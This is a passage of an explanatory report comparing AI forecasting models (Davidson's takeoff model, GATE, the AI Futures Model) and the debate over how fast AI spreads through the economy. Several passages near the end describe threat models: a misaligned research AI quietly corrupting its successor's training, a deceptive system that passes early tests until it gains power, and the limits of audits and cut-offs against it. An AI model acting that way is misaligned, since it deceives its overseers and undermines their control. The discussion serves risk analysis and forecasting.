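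The time between the points is the effective FLOP gap divided by how fast effective compute grows. Davidson uses this term for the extra effective compute needed to train an AI that can do everything, compared with one that can do 20% (a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation). His best guess for the gap was four orders of magnitude, with anything from one to eight possible. The evidence is thin. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training computation as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more jumps of that size, or about five orders of magnitude, might cross the gap. Comparisons of brain size and ability in people and other animals suggest about two. Jobs are also hard to split up, which suggests a narrower gap, because an AI that can usefully take over part of a job may already be close to doing all of it.

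To estimate the speed, Davidson first assumed that nobody used AI to improve AI. Effective compute in the largest training run would then grow by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, slowing to 0.4 once that run was using as large a share of the world's chips as it could get. Crossing the gap would take about eight years.

Automation shortens this. If AI takes over a fraction *x* of the tasks, people can concentrate on the others, and the AI can do its own share in enormous quantities. Davidson's simplified formula gives a range for the effect on output:

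smallest gain = 1 / (1 − *x*)

largest gain = 1 / (1 − *x*)^3

Automating half the tasks raises output between twofold and eightfold, and automating three-quarters raises it between fourfold and 64-fold. The upper figure is finite, however many AIs there are, because the remaining human tasks limit total output. Each upper figure is the cube of the lower one, and the exponent of 3 comes from a guess about how strong that bottleneck is. The same formula applies to research, so AI progress accelerates before effective compute has finished crossing the gap.

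The full model adds other constraints, such as machinery and the computing power for experiments. With Davidson's best-guess inputs, it gives about twelve years without automation and five with it. Across 10,000 runs with randomly chosen inputs, the median was 2.9 years, with one run in ten below 0.8 years and one in ten above 12.5. The median fell below five years partly because many runs had a low training requirement, which rules out a wide gap, and partly because AI research may be easier to automate than the rest of the economy.

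Davidson's model assumes that some amount of computation would have been enough to train human-level AI with 2020 methods. That amount affects the result more than any other input, followed by the size of the gap. With his central figures, the world could run about ten trillion human-level systems by the time somebody trained one, mainly because he assumed a very large training run.

Davidson's median date for full automation was 2043. The analyst John Crox reran the model with data gathered since then and got 2030. The new growth rate also shortens the takeoff. At 10.7-fold a year, effective compute would cross a gap of four orders of magnitude in just under four years even without any help from AI, about half of Davidson's original eight years. That assumes developers can keep increasing their spending at the present rate.

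For a given training requirement, a wider gap means a slower takeoff but an earlier arrival of human-level AI, because useful but limited AI appears sooner and helps to develop its successors. Davidson finds it hard to believe that human-level AI would arrive decades after weaker systems start earning tens of trillions of dollars a year, unless it needs an extremely large training run. Otherwise, that income would pay for much larger training runs, which would produce human-level AI within about ten years.

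Davidson's simulation assumes no delay between developing AI and using it. He thinks real delays would lengthen the takeoff, but expects them to be small in AI research and chip production, where there are fewer regulations and no wary customers. After allowing for these delays and for the chance of a sudden jump in ability, he kept his median takeoff length of three years but widened the range, with a 10% chance of less than four months and a 10% chance of more than twenty years.

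He also distinguished what AI could do from its actual effect on the economy. Because of deployment delays, he thought AI might become able to kill everyone before it actually added $10 trillion a year to output. Economic statistics would then not yet show the boom that was supposed to come first.

### GATE

Davidson specified in advance how spending would rise once the world "woke up" to AI, which he assumed would be when AI could do 6% of cognitive tasks. Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, described in *GATE* (2025), instead calculates spending from its returns. In this model, investment funds chips and research, which make AI more capable. More capable AI automates more tasks, which raises output, and some of the extra output funds further investment.

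GATE treats computing power in more detail than the other models. It assumes that better software improves every chip already installed, while better hardware improves only new chips, and that about 30% of the stock of chips wears out or becomes obsolete each year. Building quickly also costs more, because chip factories take around two years to construct. With illustrative values of 1 for the size of this penalty in GATE's cost formula and 3 for its exponent, adding chips at a rate equal to the entire existing stock each year costs more than twice as much per chip as adding a tenth of the stock. The model also limits the total amount of computing so that waste heat doesn't damage the planet, though the limit is far above the amount that exists now.

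A simple rule converts computation into automation. AI automates no new tasks until effective compute reaches a threshold. The automated share then rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute until AI can do everything. Suppose full automation takes 10^36 operations, the threshold is 10^32, and the starting share is negligible. AI can then do a quarter of all tasks at 10^33, half at 10^34 and everything at 10^36. The distance between the threshold and full automation, for which GATE uses Davidson's term, is the main influence on how suddenly automation arrives. The total compute required for full automation strongly affects when it arrives.

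Users choose GATE's input values, so it is better described as a tool for exploring assumptions than as a single forecast. It projects, over time, world output, investment, the size of the largest training run and the share of tasks that AI performs.

The model's assumption about deployment is extreme. A "social planner", an imaginary decision-maker who aims to maximise people's consumption over time, controls the whole economy. In the basic version, the planner knows the future. AI takes over a task whenever the benefit exceeds the cost, without procurement, lawsuits or union agreements. No company can hold a system back for its own use or release one early to beat a rival. An optional setting makes the planner uncertain about how much computation is needed for automation, which tends to delay investment.

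GATE includes one kind of slow adjustment. Users can assume that displaced workers either move immediately to tasks AI can't yet do or stay out of work permanently. With half of all tasks automated, unlimited AI labour, and the bottleneck strength Davidson assumed, the economy's effective labour supply rises eightfold if the workers move but only fourfold if they can't. The real effect is presumably somewhere in between, since moving takes time.

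GATE's omissions could make its forecasts too fast in some respects and too slow in others. It has no separate role for data, and the need for data would probably slow automation, especially of physical work, where data are expensive to collect. It also treats manual and intellectual tasks alike. However, it ignores the possibility that AI will speed up science in general, so it may underestimate economic growth.

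### From AI 2027 to the AI Futures Model

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) instead tells a month-by-month story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over first its programming and then its research. The story has two endings, one in which the developers slow down and one in which they race. 2027 was the year the team thought most likely for AGI when they published the story in April 2025. Many readers missed that the team's median dates were somewhat later. The median can fall after the most likely year when a forecast has a long tail of late possibilities.

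The same group, the AI Futures Project, has since built a quantitative model called the AI Futures Model, which it updates every few months. The model traces how a leading AI company automates coding and then research taste (skill at choosing and interpreting experiments), along with any acceleration that follows. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

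At first the model set the difficulty of that milestone using METR's time horizons, which measure how long a skilled person takes to do programming tasks that an AI can complete with a given reliability. The horizon had been growing exponentially, so the forecasters had to estimate how long it would need to be to reach the milestone. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The change reflected faster growth in the horizon and Kokotajlo's decision to lower the required horizon from three years to one after being very impressed by Claude Opus 4.6. Relying on a forecaster's judgement for this single threshold is a weak point of the method, since nobody can say which horizon would let a company do without programmers.

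In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways to set the difficulty, from AI companies' revenue and from how much AI speeds up their programmers. They preferred the speed-up. Their simplest version assumes that the speed-up factor minus one grows exponentially:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂[(required speed-up − 1) / (present speed-up − 1)]

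Kokotajlo estimated a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required speed-up of 20. The formula then gives a wait of 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which leads to May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, closer to the one suggested by surveys of Anthropic's staff, the date moves to November 2027. If the present speed-up were only 1.04, near the bottom of what Kokotajlo considered possible, the wait would be 44 months, until 2030. The present speed-up matters most to the result, but it is also one of the hardest inputs to measure because people are bad at judging how much AI helps them.

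*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* takes a forecast of the company's future compute supply as given. The August version also began to simulate the leading training run explicitly, because a better algorithm is of little use until someone has trained a model with it, and this slowed the predicted takeoff somewhat. The model leaves out AI that designs better chips or builds them faster, and it assumes that data will improve in step with algorithms. Eli Lifland adjusted his personal forecast for both, expecting data problems to delay the Automated Coder somewhat and AI-assisted hardware to speed up what comes after it.

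The model requires only that the company use its own systems, so deployment in hospitals or law firms does not affect the result. It assumes that the company does this as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or voluntary slowdown. It uses revenue only to gauge how capable the systems are.

### The revision of November 2026

When the group graded *AI 2027* in August, it found that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Less than three months later, METR published its assessment of Anthropic, and the group concluded that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

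In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's report to estimate that AI progress had sped up to 1.7 times its earlier pace. In August, even Kokotajlo, who made the group's most aggressive forecast, had put the chance of an acceleration that large by November at less than 4%.

The revision focuses on two milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) exists when a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually every cognitive task and could automate all white-collar work. A SAR needs to be superhuman only at AI research, but the revision predicts that it will lead to a TED-AI fairly soon.

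Kokotajlo previously gave a SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. He and his coauthors now all expect one in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down a lot, and they put the chance of a TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%. They want developers to pause or substantially slow their work because they don't think any company is on track to align a SAR.

The forecast date for a SAR depends on the method. A linear extrapolation of recent growth in research taste gives July or September 2027, depending on how uncertainty is handled. Anthropic's figures for the share of its research tasks that AI performs point to late 2027. An exponential extrapolation of staff members' reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028.

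The earliest date comes from the AI Futures Model itself. Among its simulated histories in which AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026, the median arrival date for a SAR is February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May moves the dates later, because most of the histories that meet the first condition accelerate more steeply than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 between May and November.

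The problem with this filtering is that hardly any of Kokotajlo's simulations matched the new estimate, so it relies on a small and unusual part of a model that had just failed badly. The surviving runs are a good guide to the future if only the model's parameters were wrong, but if its structure was wrong, they may match the present for reasons that won't last. A search for the cause of the failure was inconclusive.

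The measurement might also be wrong. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration as low as 1.3, and how much its report should change a forecast depends on how much one trusts it. Suppose a forecaster really had given a 4% chance to an acceleration of 1.7 or more, and that METR's evidence is five times as likely if the acceleration is that high as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the chance rises to about 17%. If the evidence is fifty times as likely, it rises to about 68%. The forecasters treat METR's estimate as strong evidence, and they probably never fully believed their own model's 4%.

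Most of the methods use recent data from Anthropic, and the forecasters name METR's report as their biggest single reason for changing their minds, so agreement among the methods is less reassuring than it looks. Mowshowitz thinks the revision goes in the right direction but puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a serious possibility.

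### Erdil's longer wait

Ege Erdil accepts much of what Kokotajlo says about the importance of AI but expects AI to develop along a different path. In the debate Patel hosted in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

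Erdil mainly doubts the software intelligence explosion. He doesn't think present evidence justifies much confidence that better software, with little new real-world data, could produce roughly ten years of progress in six months. In his view, automating the whole economy takes far more compute, data and deployment than automating research does. Progress towards economy-wide automation would depend on building more hardware and using AI in more kinds of work, neither of which can happen inside a laboratory over a few months.

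GATE's limitations give this view some support. Training data for physical jobs is expensive to collect, and a company can't get all of it by running more experiments on its own servers. A system might be excellent at testing new algorithms but have had little practice managing a building site. Kokotajlo replies that today's models need so much data because they learn inefficiently, and that automated researchers would soon correct this and create AI that learns a new job from experience about as flexibly as a person does. The two forecasters therefore disagree about whether broad competence requires broad experience or whether enough research can substitute for it.

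If an explosion would lead quickly to full automation, then 20 of the 50 percentage points Erdil assigns to full automation by 2040 come before 2029, and the other 30 are spread over the following decade or so. On this reading, the next few years are riskier, year for year, than the 2030s. Someone who knew only his median of 2040 would miss this and might conclude that nothing much could happen soon.

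Replacing Kokotajlo's 50% with Erdil's 20% reduces the chance of an early explosion by a factor of 2.5. If alignment could decide the outcome only through such an explosion, *p* would fall by the same factor, which is a modest change when billions of lives could be lost. The two men noticed that their probabilities were not very far apart. They agreed that the world needs a plan on either view, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if it may need a global treaty.

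### A powerful system that nobody outside has used

The four models compare as follows:

| Model | Computing power | Deployment | Main output | What moves the result most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors (2020) | Follows trends in spending, chip prices and algorithms | Absent | Date when training becomes affordable; median about 2050 | Growth in algorithmic efficiency |
| Davidson (2023) | Grows with investment, then faster as AI automates research | No delay | Years from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks; median about 3 | Training requirement, then the size of the gap |
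| GATE (2025) | Comes from investment, at a rising cost if builders hurry | No delay wherever it pays | Paths for output, investment and automation, depending on the settings | The gap for speed, the total requirement for the date |
| AI Futures Model (2026) | Takes the leading company's supply as given | Only the company's own use matters | Dates for stages of research automation | The present speed-up from AI and its growth rate |

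Suppose that in 2027 a company has a SAR, uses it only to develop a successor, and tells nobody. Economic output hardly changes, but if the SAR is misaligned, it could already be corrupting the successor's training.

The AI Futures Model is the only one of the four designed to capture this situation, because its milestones describe what a company could do with its own staff and chips. Planned Obsolescence points out that the AI Futures Project tracks the cognitive abilities of AI systems, while GATE and Davidson's report mainly use economic output. Cognitive ability could rise smoothly for years before people outside the AI companies noticed any change in physical technology.

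Davidson's framework counts the tasks that AI could readily do, whether or not anyone uses it for them, and tracks research tasks separately from the rest of the economy. A SAR would therefore show up as nearly complete automation of AI research. But his simulated growth figures assume that the economy uses AI immediately, so a forecaster could not rely on real output matching them as a sign that a SAR had arrived.

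The biological anchors model would reflect only that somebody could now afford a large enough training run. If the SAR had needed less computation than the anchors suggest, which is quite possible for a system that specialises in research, the model would still predict that transformative AI was years away.

GATE captures almost nothing of how a company might use AI in its own research before releasing it. The model measures research by the money spent on it, not by who or what does the work, so a company that replaced its researchers with AI on the same budget would look unchanged. GATE also cannot represent a capable system that sits unused, because its planner puts every profitable system to work at once. The model is useful for studying how automation might affect consumption, investment and growth after release, but low output in GATE is not evidence that an unreleased system is safe.

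None of the four models has a variable for whether the AI is aligned. Davidson says his framework can't predict when AI will understand its own situation, become superhuman at deception, or be able to kill everyone if misaligned. Brendan Halstead comes closest to addressing alignment in any of these forecasts. He thought, in the August update, that AI systems' poor judgement and poor alignment might delay the Automated Coder more than a lack of technical skill would. If he is right, a company in a hurry will have a commercial reason to work on alignment, at least on the failures it can see.

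## How fast AI spreads through the economy

Davidson's model and GATE both leave out the delay between developing an AI and using it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, who make the best-known case that AI will spread slowly, think this delay will largely determine when AI transforms the economy.

### A speed limit at every stage

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor divide the spread of a technology into four steps: inventing a method, turning it into products, people using those products, and firms, laws and customs changing in response. Each step has its own obstacles, so speeding up the first does little to speed up the others.

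AI products arrive slowly because an AI that can usually do a task may still be too unreliable to do it unsupervised. AlphaZero could learn chess in hours because it played against itself and its mistakes did no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more realistic driving, which produced better data. But that took more than two decades because developers could expand testing only as far as was safe at each stage. In their debate *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss two such delays: developers have to wait for real-world failures to learn from, and people may not want to be test subjects.

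Much of what an organisation knows is unwritten. An AI might have to learn it separately in each organisation, and privacy rules may stop developers from pooling what it learns.

Adoption takes even longer where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor collected about 50 uses of machine learning that predict people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most used simple, decades-old statistical methods. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a tool that the medical software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. This made the tool look accurate on old records, but didn't help it warn doctors who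 hadn't yet suspected sepsis.

Even after a good product exists, people have to change their habits to use it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) point out that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. Institutions can be slower than individuals because many parties have to agree on a change. Air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the drawbacks of the delay.

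The steps also form a loop, since developers learn what to fix by watching people use the last version. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the essay, identifies this as one of the essay's main assumptions. If a developer could teach an AI most jobs in the laboratory, progress wouldn't have to wait for customers to use each version. Christiano thinks this is possible for superintelligence. In his November 2026 interview with Patel, he explained why people could have very little chance of competing with a system trained entirely inside a data centre.

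### Forty years of dynamos

The main historical evidence comes from the economic historian Paul David's study of factory electrification. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station in 1882, electricity spread through industry without much effect on measured productivity.

A steam-powered factory had one big engine that turned long shafts under the ceiling. Belts carried power from the shafts down to the machines, so the machines had to stand where the shafts could reach them. At first, many owners only replaced the engine with an electric motor, which gained them little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor and owners could arrange machines in the order of the work, as on a production line. This required new buildings, new ways of managing the work, and workers with different training. Nobody knew the best arrangement in advance,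 so firms had to find it by experiment.

Steam had been slower. According to Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow*, Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712 to pump water out of mines. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts, whose work the IMF (2025) summarizes, found that steam raised productivity noticeably only after 1830. For a long time, the industries that used it were too small a part of the economy to raise overall productivity much. If an industry accounts for 2% of output and its productivity grows by 10% a year, it adds only 0.2 percentage points to national growth.

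These examples show that an important technology can take decades to affect economic statistics, which weakens any argument that AI must be unimportant because its effects are still hard to see. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that people who expect rapid diffusion cite electrification for this reason.

But to electrify, factory owners had to replace expensive buildings and machines, while a firm can run AI on the computers and internet connections it already has. AI could also help a firm redesign its operations, which an electric motor could not do for a factory.

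### Weak links

The economist Charles Jones has a different explanation for slow transformation. When a piece of work requires several tasks, the ones AI can't do (the "weak links") limit how fast the work gets done, however quickly AI does the others.

Suppose a project takes 100 hours and AI makes 90 of them instantaneous. The other 10 hours remain, so the same people can complete at most ten projects in the time that one used to take. More generally, if AI takes over a share *s* of the original time and does that part *k* times as fast:

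speed-up = 1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*)

When *s* is 90%, an AI that works ten times as fast as people speeds up the whole project 5.3 times. An AI that works a hundred times as fast speeds it up 9.2 times, and no AI, however fast, can speed it up more than 10 times. Only automating more of the tasks can raise that limit, to 20 times when *s* is 95% and 100 times when *s* is 99%.

Automating the last few tasks therefore matters far more than automating the first few. Automating the first half of the work only doubles the pace, while going from 90% to 99% raises the limit on the pace tenfold. Weak links are a good reason to expect a slow start, but an economy that has hardly seemed to change for years might then change quickly as the last obstacles disappear.

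The tenfold limit also holds only if the tasks are needed in fixed proportions. If plentiful engineering design can partly make up for scarce construction labour, output can rise further. Davidson's formula, with his guess about how strong the bottleneck is, allows up to a thousandfold increase when AI does 90% of the tasks. Output could also rise less, because the people whose work AI takes over may be unable to do the remaining tasks. For example, if a law firm's AI drafts documents instantly but the court hears no more cases than before, clients wait just as long.

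Narayanan and Kapoor expect the weakest sector of the economy to limit long-term growth in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025). They add in their guide that AI often speeds up work that earlier technologies had already made efficient, while the bottleneck lies elsewhere. The gains may also cancel out in law and science. For example, neither side in a lawsuit is better off if both can produce twice as many documents.

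### Who uses AI, and how much

People disagree about how fast AI is spreading today, even though there is plenty of data. One reason is that surveys often count anyone who uses AI at all.

A survey found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product. Personal computers had reached only 20% within three years of theirs. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a PC cost far more than a chatbot, and that most people in the survey used AI only occasionally. Generative AI accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours and raised labour productivity by an estimated 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points.

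Both ends of the productivity range are a quarter of the corresponding share of hours, so the estimate implies that people are about 25% more productive while using AI. If people used AI in half of all working hours and the benefit stayed the same, productivity would rise by 12.5%. Spread over ten years, that is about 1.2% a year, which would be very welcome but wouldn't transform the economy. To do that, AI would have to do whole jobs or make people several times as productive.

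According to the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), 40% of American employees said they used AI at work in 2025, twice the share in 2023. The report adds that the internet took about five years to reach the level of adoption AI reached in two.

Surveys of how many doctors use AI give very different results depending on which uses they ask about. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for tasks like transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

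Firms have adopted AI more slowly than individuals. *The emerging AI 'revolution tranquille' in America* (2025) reports that adoption was concentrated in a small minority of American firms, mostly large ones or those in fields such as information technology and professional services. Construction, wholesale trade and small businesses had barely started.

How fast AI spreads also varies greatly by occupation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI coding assistants became widespread among programmers within one to four years of their release. Medical systems that match human accuracy in research often need another three to five years for regulators to approve them, clinics to integrate them and doctors to learn to use them. Small and medium-sized firms, which employ 60% of the world's workers, often lack the expertise or money to integrate AI.

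A delay of three to five years for a medical product is long, but much shorter than the decades Narayanan and Kapoor forecast for reorganising whole sectors. Reorganising a sector involves many products and interdependent changes. Still, if a heavily regulated industry can adopt a single system in five years, most of the remaining delay must come from reorganisation.

AI's effect on the economy was still hard to detect in 2026. In a May essay in their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan discuss the journalist Derek Thompson's review of the American data. Economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation. Kapoor and Narayanan expected this, but the data would also look this way early in a faster transition, while firms are still paying to reorganise and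 have yet to benefit.

### Why revenue growth slowed in 2026

Revenue is in some ways a better measure than a survey, because customers have to find a product useful enough to pay for it. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) tracks the run rates of OpenAI and Anthropic, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Their combined run rate tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026.

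Growth slowed soon afterwards, at least at Anthropic. Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*, gives its revenue for the first three quarters of the year as $4.8 billion, $11.6 billion and $16.8 billion. Revenue rose 141% in the second quarter and 45% in the third. Growth of 45% a quarter would still more than quadruple revenue in a year, but Blodget calculates that sales barely grew between July and September. An outside estimate in October put the annual run rate at about $74 billion, up from $65 billion at the end of July, a pace that would somewhat less than double it in a year. The company still expected to reach $110 billion by the end of December, according to *AI交易，增速开始不及预期* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu that draws on the *Financial Times* and Reuters.

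In his November interview with Christiano, Patel asked why revenue growth was slowing if, as METR had found, AI progress had doubled. Timing may be part of the explanation. METR dated the start of the acceleration at Anthropic to October 2025, and the company's revenue run rate more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. Over the whole period, faster progress and faster sales went together, and the slowdown came later.

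Competition also makes one company's sales a poor measure of overall AI use. Huxiu reports that OpenAI released a strong new model in July, that Meta and Microsoft, both important Anthropic customers, began using more of their own AI tools, and that Chinese developers were competing with cheap open models. Anthropic also chose to limit some sales connected with distillation, which means training one model on another's output. All of this could hold down Anthropic's revenue even while total AI use grew.

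A third possibility is that METR's headline figure exaggerates how useful AI is in practice because it comes from benchmarks. This would support part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, since they have long said that benchmarks do this. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates extrapolated from benchmarks with data from inside OpenAI and Google. It compared the length of the longest tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long they take people. The benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as what OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times as long as what Google observed.

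Regulation and unfamiliarity can't explain gaps that large, because nobody is better placed to use AI than the companies that make it. The models are evidently much worse at messy real work than at benchmark tasks. This weakness would slow adoption everywhere, but it is a limit on ability that developers may remove with better training. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on the other limits still slowing adoption after that.

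The AI industry is growing fast but is still small compared with the economy. OpenAI's annualized revenue was nearly $50 billion at the end of September, which brought the two companies' total to about $124 billion, or roughly a tenth of 1% of world output. If their combined revenue kept quadrupling every year, it would reach 5% of today's world output in less than three years. At a doubling every year, it would take between five and six years, and at 30% growth a year, about fifteen. Growth would have to fall much further to match a forecast of several decades. It may well do so, since no company can keep quadrupling its sales for long. Spending on AI could also rise well before the benefits appear, as spending on electricity did.

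### AI that does the adapting

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that they focus too much on the most cautious users, when the boldest will determine how fast AI spreads. In July 2025, after an update, the social network X's built-in chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. X took it down briefly, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions after it returned.

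One firm's caution may do little to slow AI's spread if a bolder competitor takes its customers. *Lab vs. Life* gives the example of Uber, which disregarded taxi laws. Such competition works best in markets that newcomers can enter easily. A new accountancy firm built around AI might grow quickly, while a new hospital or electricity grid would take years to build and license.

The reply also argues that earlier AI was hard to adopt because it was specialised. Before a hospital could use a sepsis tool, managers had to approve it, technicians had to connect it to the hospital's records, and doctors had to learn how it worked. A doctor can now type a treatment plan into a chatbot and ask what is missing, without involving anyone else. Lawyers have adopted chatbots in much the same way. One study found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

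Narayanan and Kapoor think such figures confuse deployment with diffusion. A company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but that is little evidence of how many use it, for how long and for what. They concede that AI feels different from earlier technologies for a real reason. People started using the internet gradually, as computers got cheaper and connections got faster. With AI, they have to decide whether to use each new capability as soon as they hear about it, even if they mostly decide against it.

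The strongest part of the AI Futures Project's reply is about systems that don't exist yet. The group attributes the long wait for self-driving cars to how inefficiently current AI learns. A teenager can learn to drive passably in ten or twenty hours at the wheel, and an AI that learned as well would not need decades of trials in each new field. It could read a firm's documents, ask its staff how things really work, write the software to connect itself to their systems, and train the people who have to work with it, whereas people had to do all the equivalent work for electricity.

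Narayanan and Kapoor answer that AI can't remove many of the obstacles by improving itself, because they lie outside it. For example, an AI can prepare an application to a drug regulator in minutes, but a trial that measures five-year survival still takes at least five years. The AI Futures Project thinks superintelligence could get round some obstacles by persuading governments to reduce bureaucracy, though it accepts that factories and robots are a bigger barrier than office work.

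The idea of weak links applies to this disagreement, because adopting a technology is itself a series of tasks. Suppose a sector would take 40 years to reorganise at the pace of electrification. If AI can do half of that work almost instantly, 20 years remain, and if it can do 90%, four years remain. The two sides mostly disagree about how much of the work has to happen at human speed. Nobody has measured that share, and it surely differs between an insurance company and a railway.

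### How strong the case is

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) describes a set of views that many people in AI safety hold together. They expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years, which they think will quickly lead to superintelligence. They also expect superintelligence to transform the world very soon after it arrives. Someone can accept the forecasts about AI's abilities and still doubt that society would change so quickly.

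Past predictions give some support for treating AI's abilities and its social effects separately. In 2021, Kokotajlo described how AI might develop up to 2026. Williams says the forecast has held up surprisingly well, while Narayanan and Kapoor say Kokotajlo has accepted that his predictions about social effects mostly got the direction wrong. Forecasters sceptical of AI's abilities have done worse. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with excellent records gave AI only a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025.

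Williams is sympathetic to the sceptics but thinks none of their arguments is conclusive. He says the arguments show at most that the transformation will be more gradual than people in AI safety expect, not that it won't happen.

The case for slow diffusion is strong for AI of roughly today's abilities. People use AI widely but not very intensively, the measured gains are modest, and firms have hardly begun to reorganise around it. The case is also strong for hospitals, construction and transport, even with much better AI, because clinical trials, buildings and new laws take time.

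The historical case for slow adoption is weaker for work that people do entirely on computers. Programmers took up AI within a few years, and competition could push others to do the same. The comparison with earlier technologies is much weaker for human-level AI, because none of them could do most of the work of their own adoption. A forecast of several years to a few decades seems easier to defend than the claim that the transition must take decades. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote to their guide that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

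The slow spread they describe is partly a recommendation, and they call their view as much a prescription as a prediction. They want regulators to restrict AI where mistakes are dangerous and people to keep supervising it. If governments relaxed the rules to keep up with a rival country, or firms decided that human supervisors cost too much, AI would spread faster than the historical record suggests.

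If AI took fifty years to spread through the economy, its effects on jobs, output and living standards would be slow, but it might still do great harm before it was widely used. In their May 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan rely on slow diffusion only in their argument about jobs. Their argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt it.

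## Whether an AI must be widely used before it can be dangerous

A human attacker can do harm with one copy of a capable AI. But a misaligned AI that nobody is directing has to act through whatever it can reach, such as files, accounts, machines and people who follow its advice. If slow adoption means that this reach grows slowly, it might protect people even from a system whose aims are badly wrong.

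### Power as something people grant

Narayanan and Kapoor give the fullest version of this argument in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They think people debating AI risk focus too much on intelligence and too little on power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. As they describe it, the fear is that rising capability gives AI systems more power, and that more power leads to a loss of human control. Alignment research addresses the second step by trying to make even a very powerful system act in people's interests. Narayanan and Kapoor expect capability to keep rising, and would rather intervene at the first step by stopping capable systems from gaining a dangerous amount of power.

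They think organisations already do this routinely. Suppose somebody tells a robot to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips. Its owner would switch it off, and nobody would put the same system in charge of a factory. Organisations let a system make important decisions only after it has done well with less important ones. Even then, its operators can audit it, set automatic cut-offs, and give it only the permissions its task requires. Companies that neglect safety may also lose business. Among developers of self-driving cars, Waymo was cautious and became the leader, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

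This is a good argument against worrying about a crudely literal-minded machine. It works less well against a system that behaves properly until it has enough power to stop doing so, because that system would pass all the early tests. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem that developers can address by examining a model's internals, using other AIs to detect deception, and building defences outside the model. But much of alignment research is this kind of work, so against a deceptive system their argument depends on that research succeeding.

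The argument also has a limited scope. Narayanan and Kapoor leave out military AI, which they say needs a separate analysis. They wrote in 2025 that risks come mainly from deploying AI, not from developing it, and repeated this in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. On this view, a model that only its developer uses would pose little danger.

### The developer as first user

Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model, often before or without public release. The usual obstacles to adoption do little to slow it, because the staff already know how to use AI, the company's systems suit it, and no outside regulator has to approve each new use.

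The AI Futures Project therefore thinks Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the wrong adopters. In its scenario, the most important adopters are the AI companies themselves, the government and the military. It cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, and the US Defense Department's $800 million of contracts with four AI companies in 2025. These figures show that officials are willing to use AI, but they don't show that officials have given it authority over anything important.

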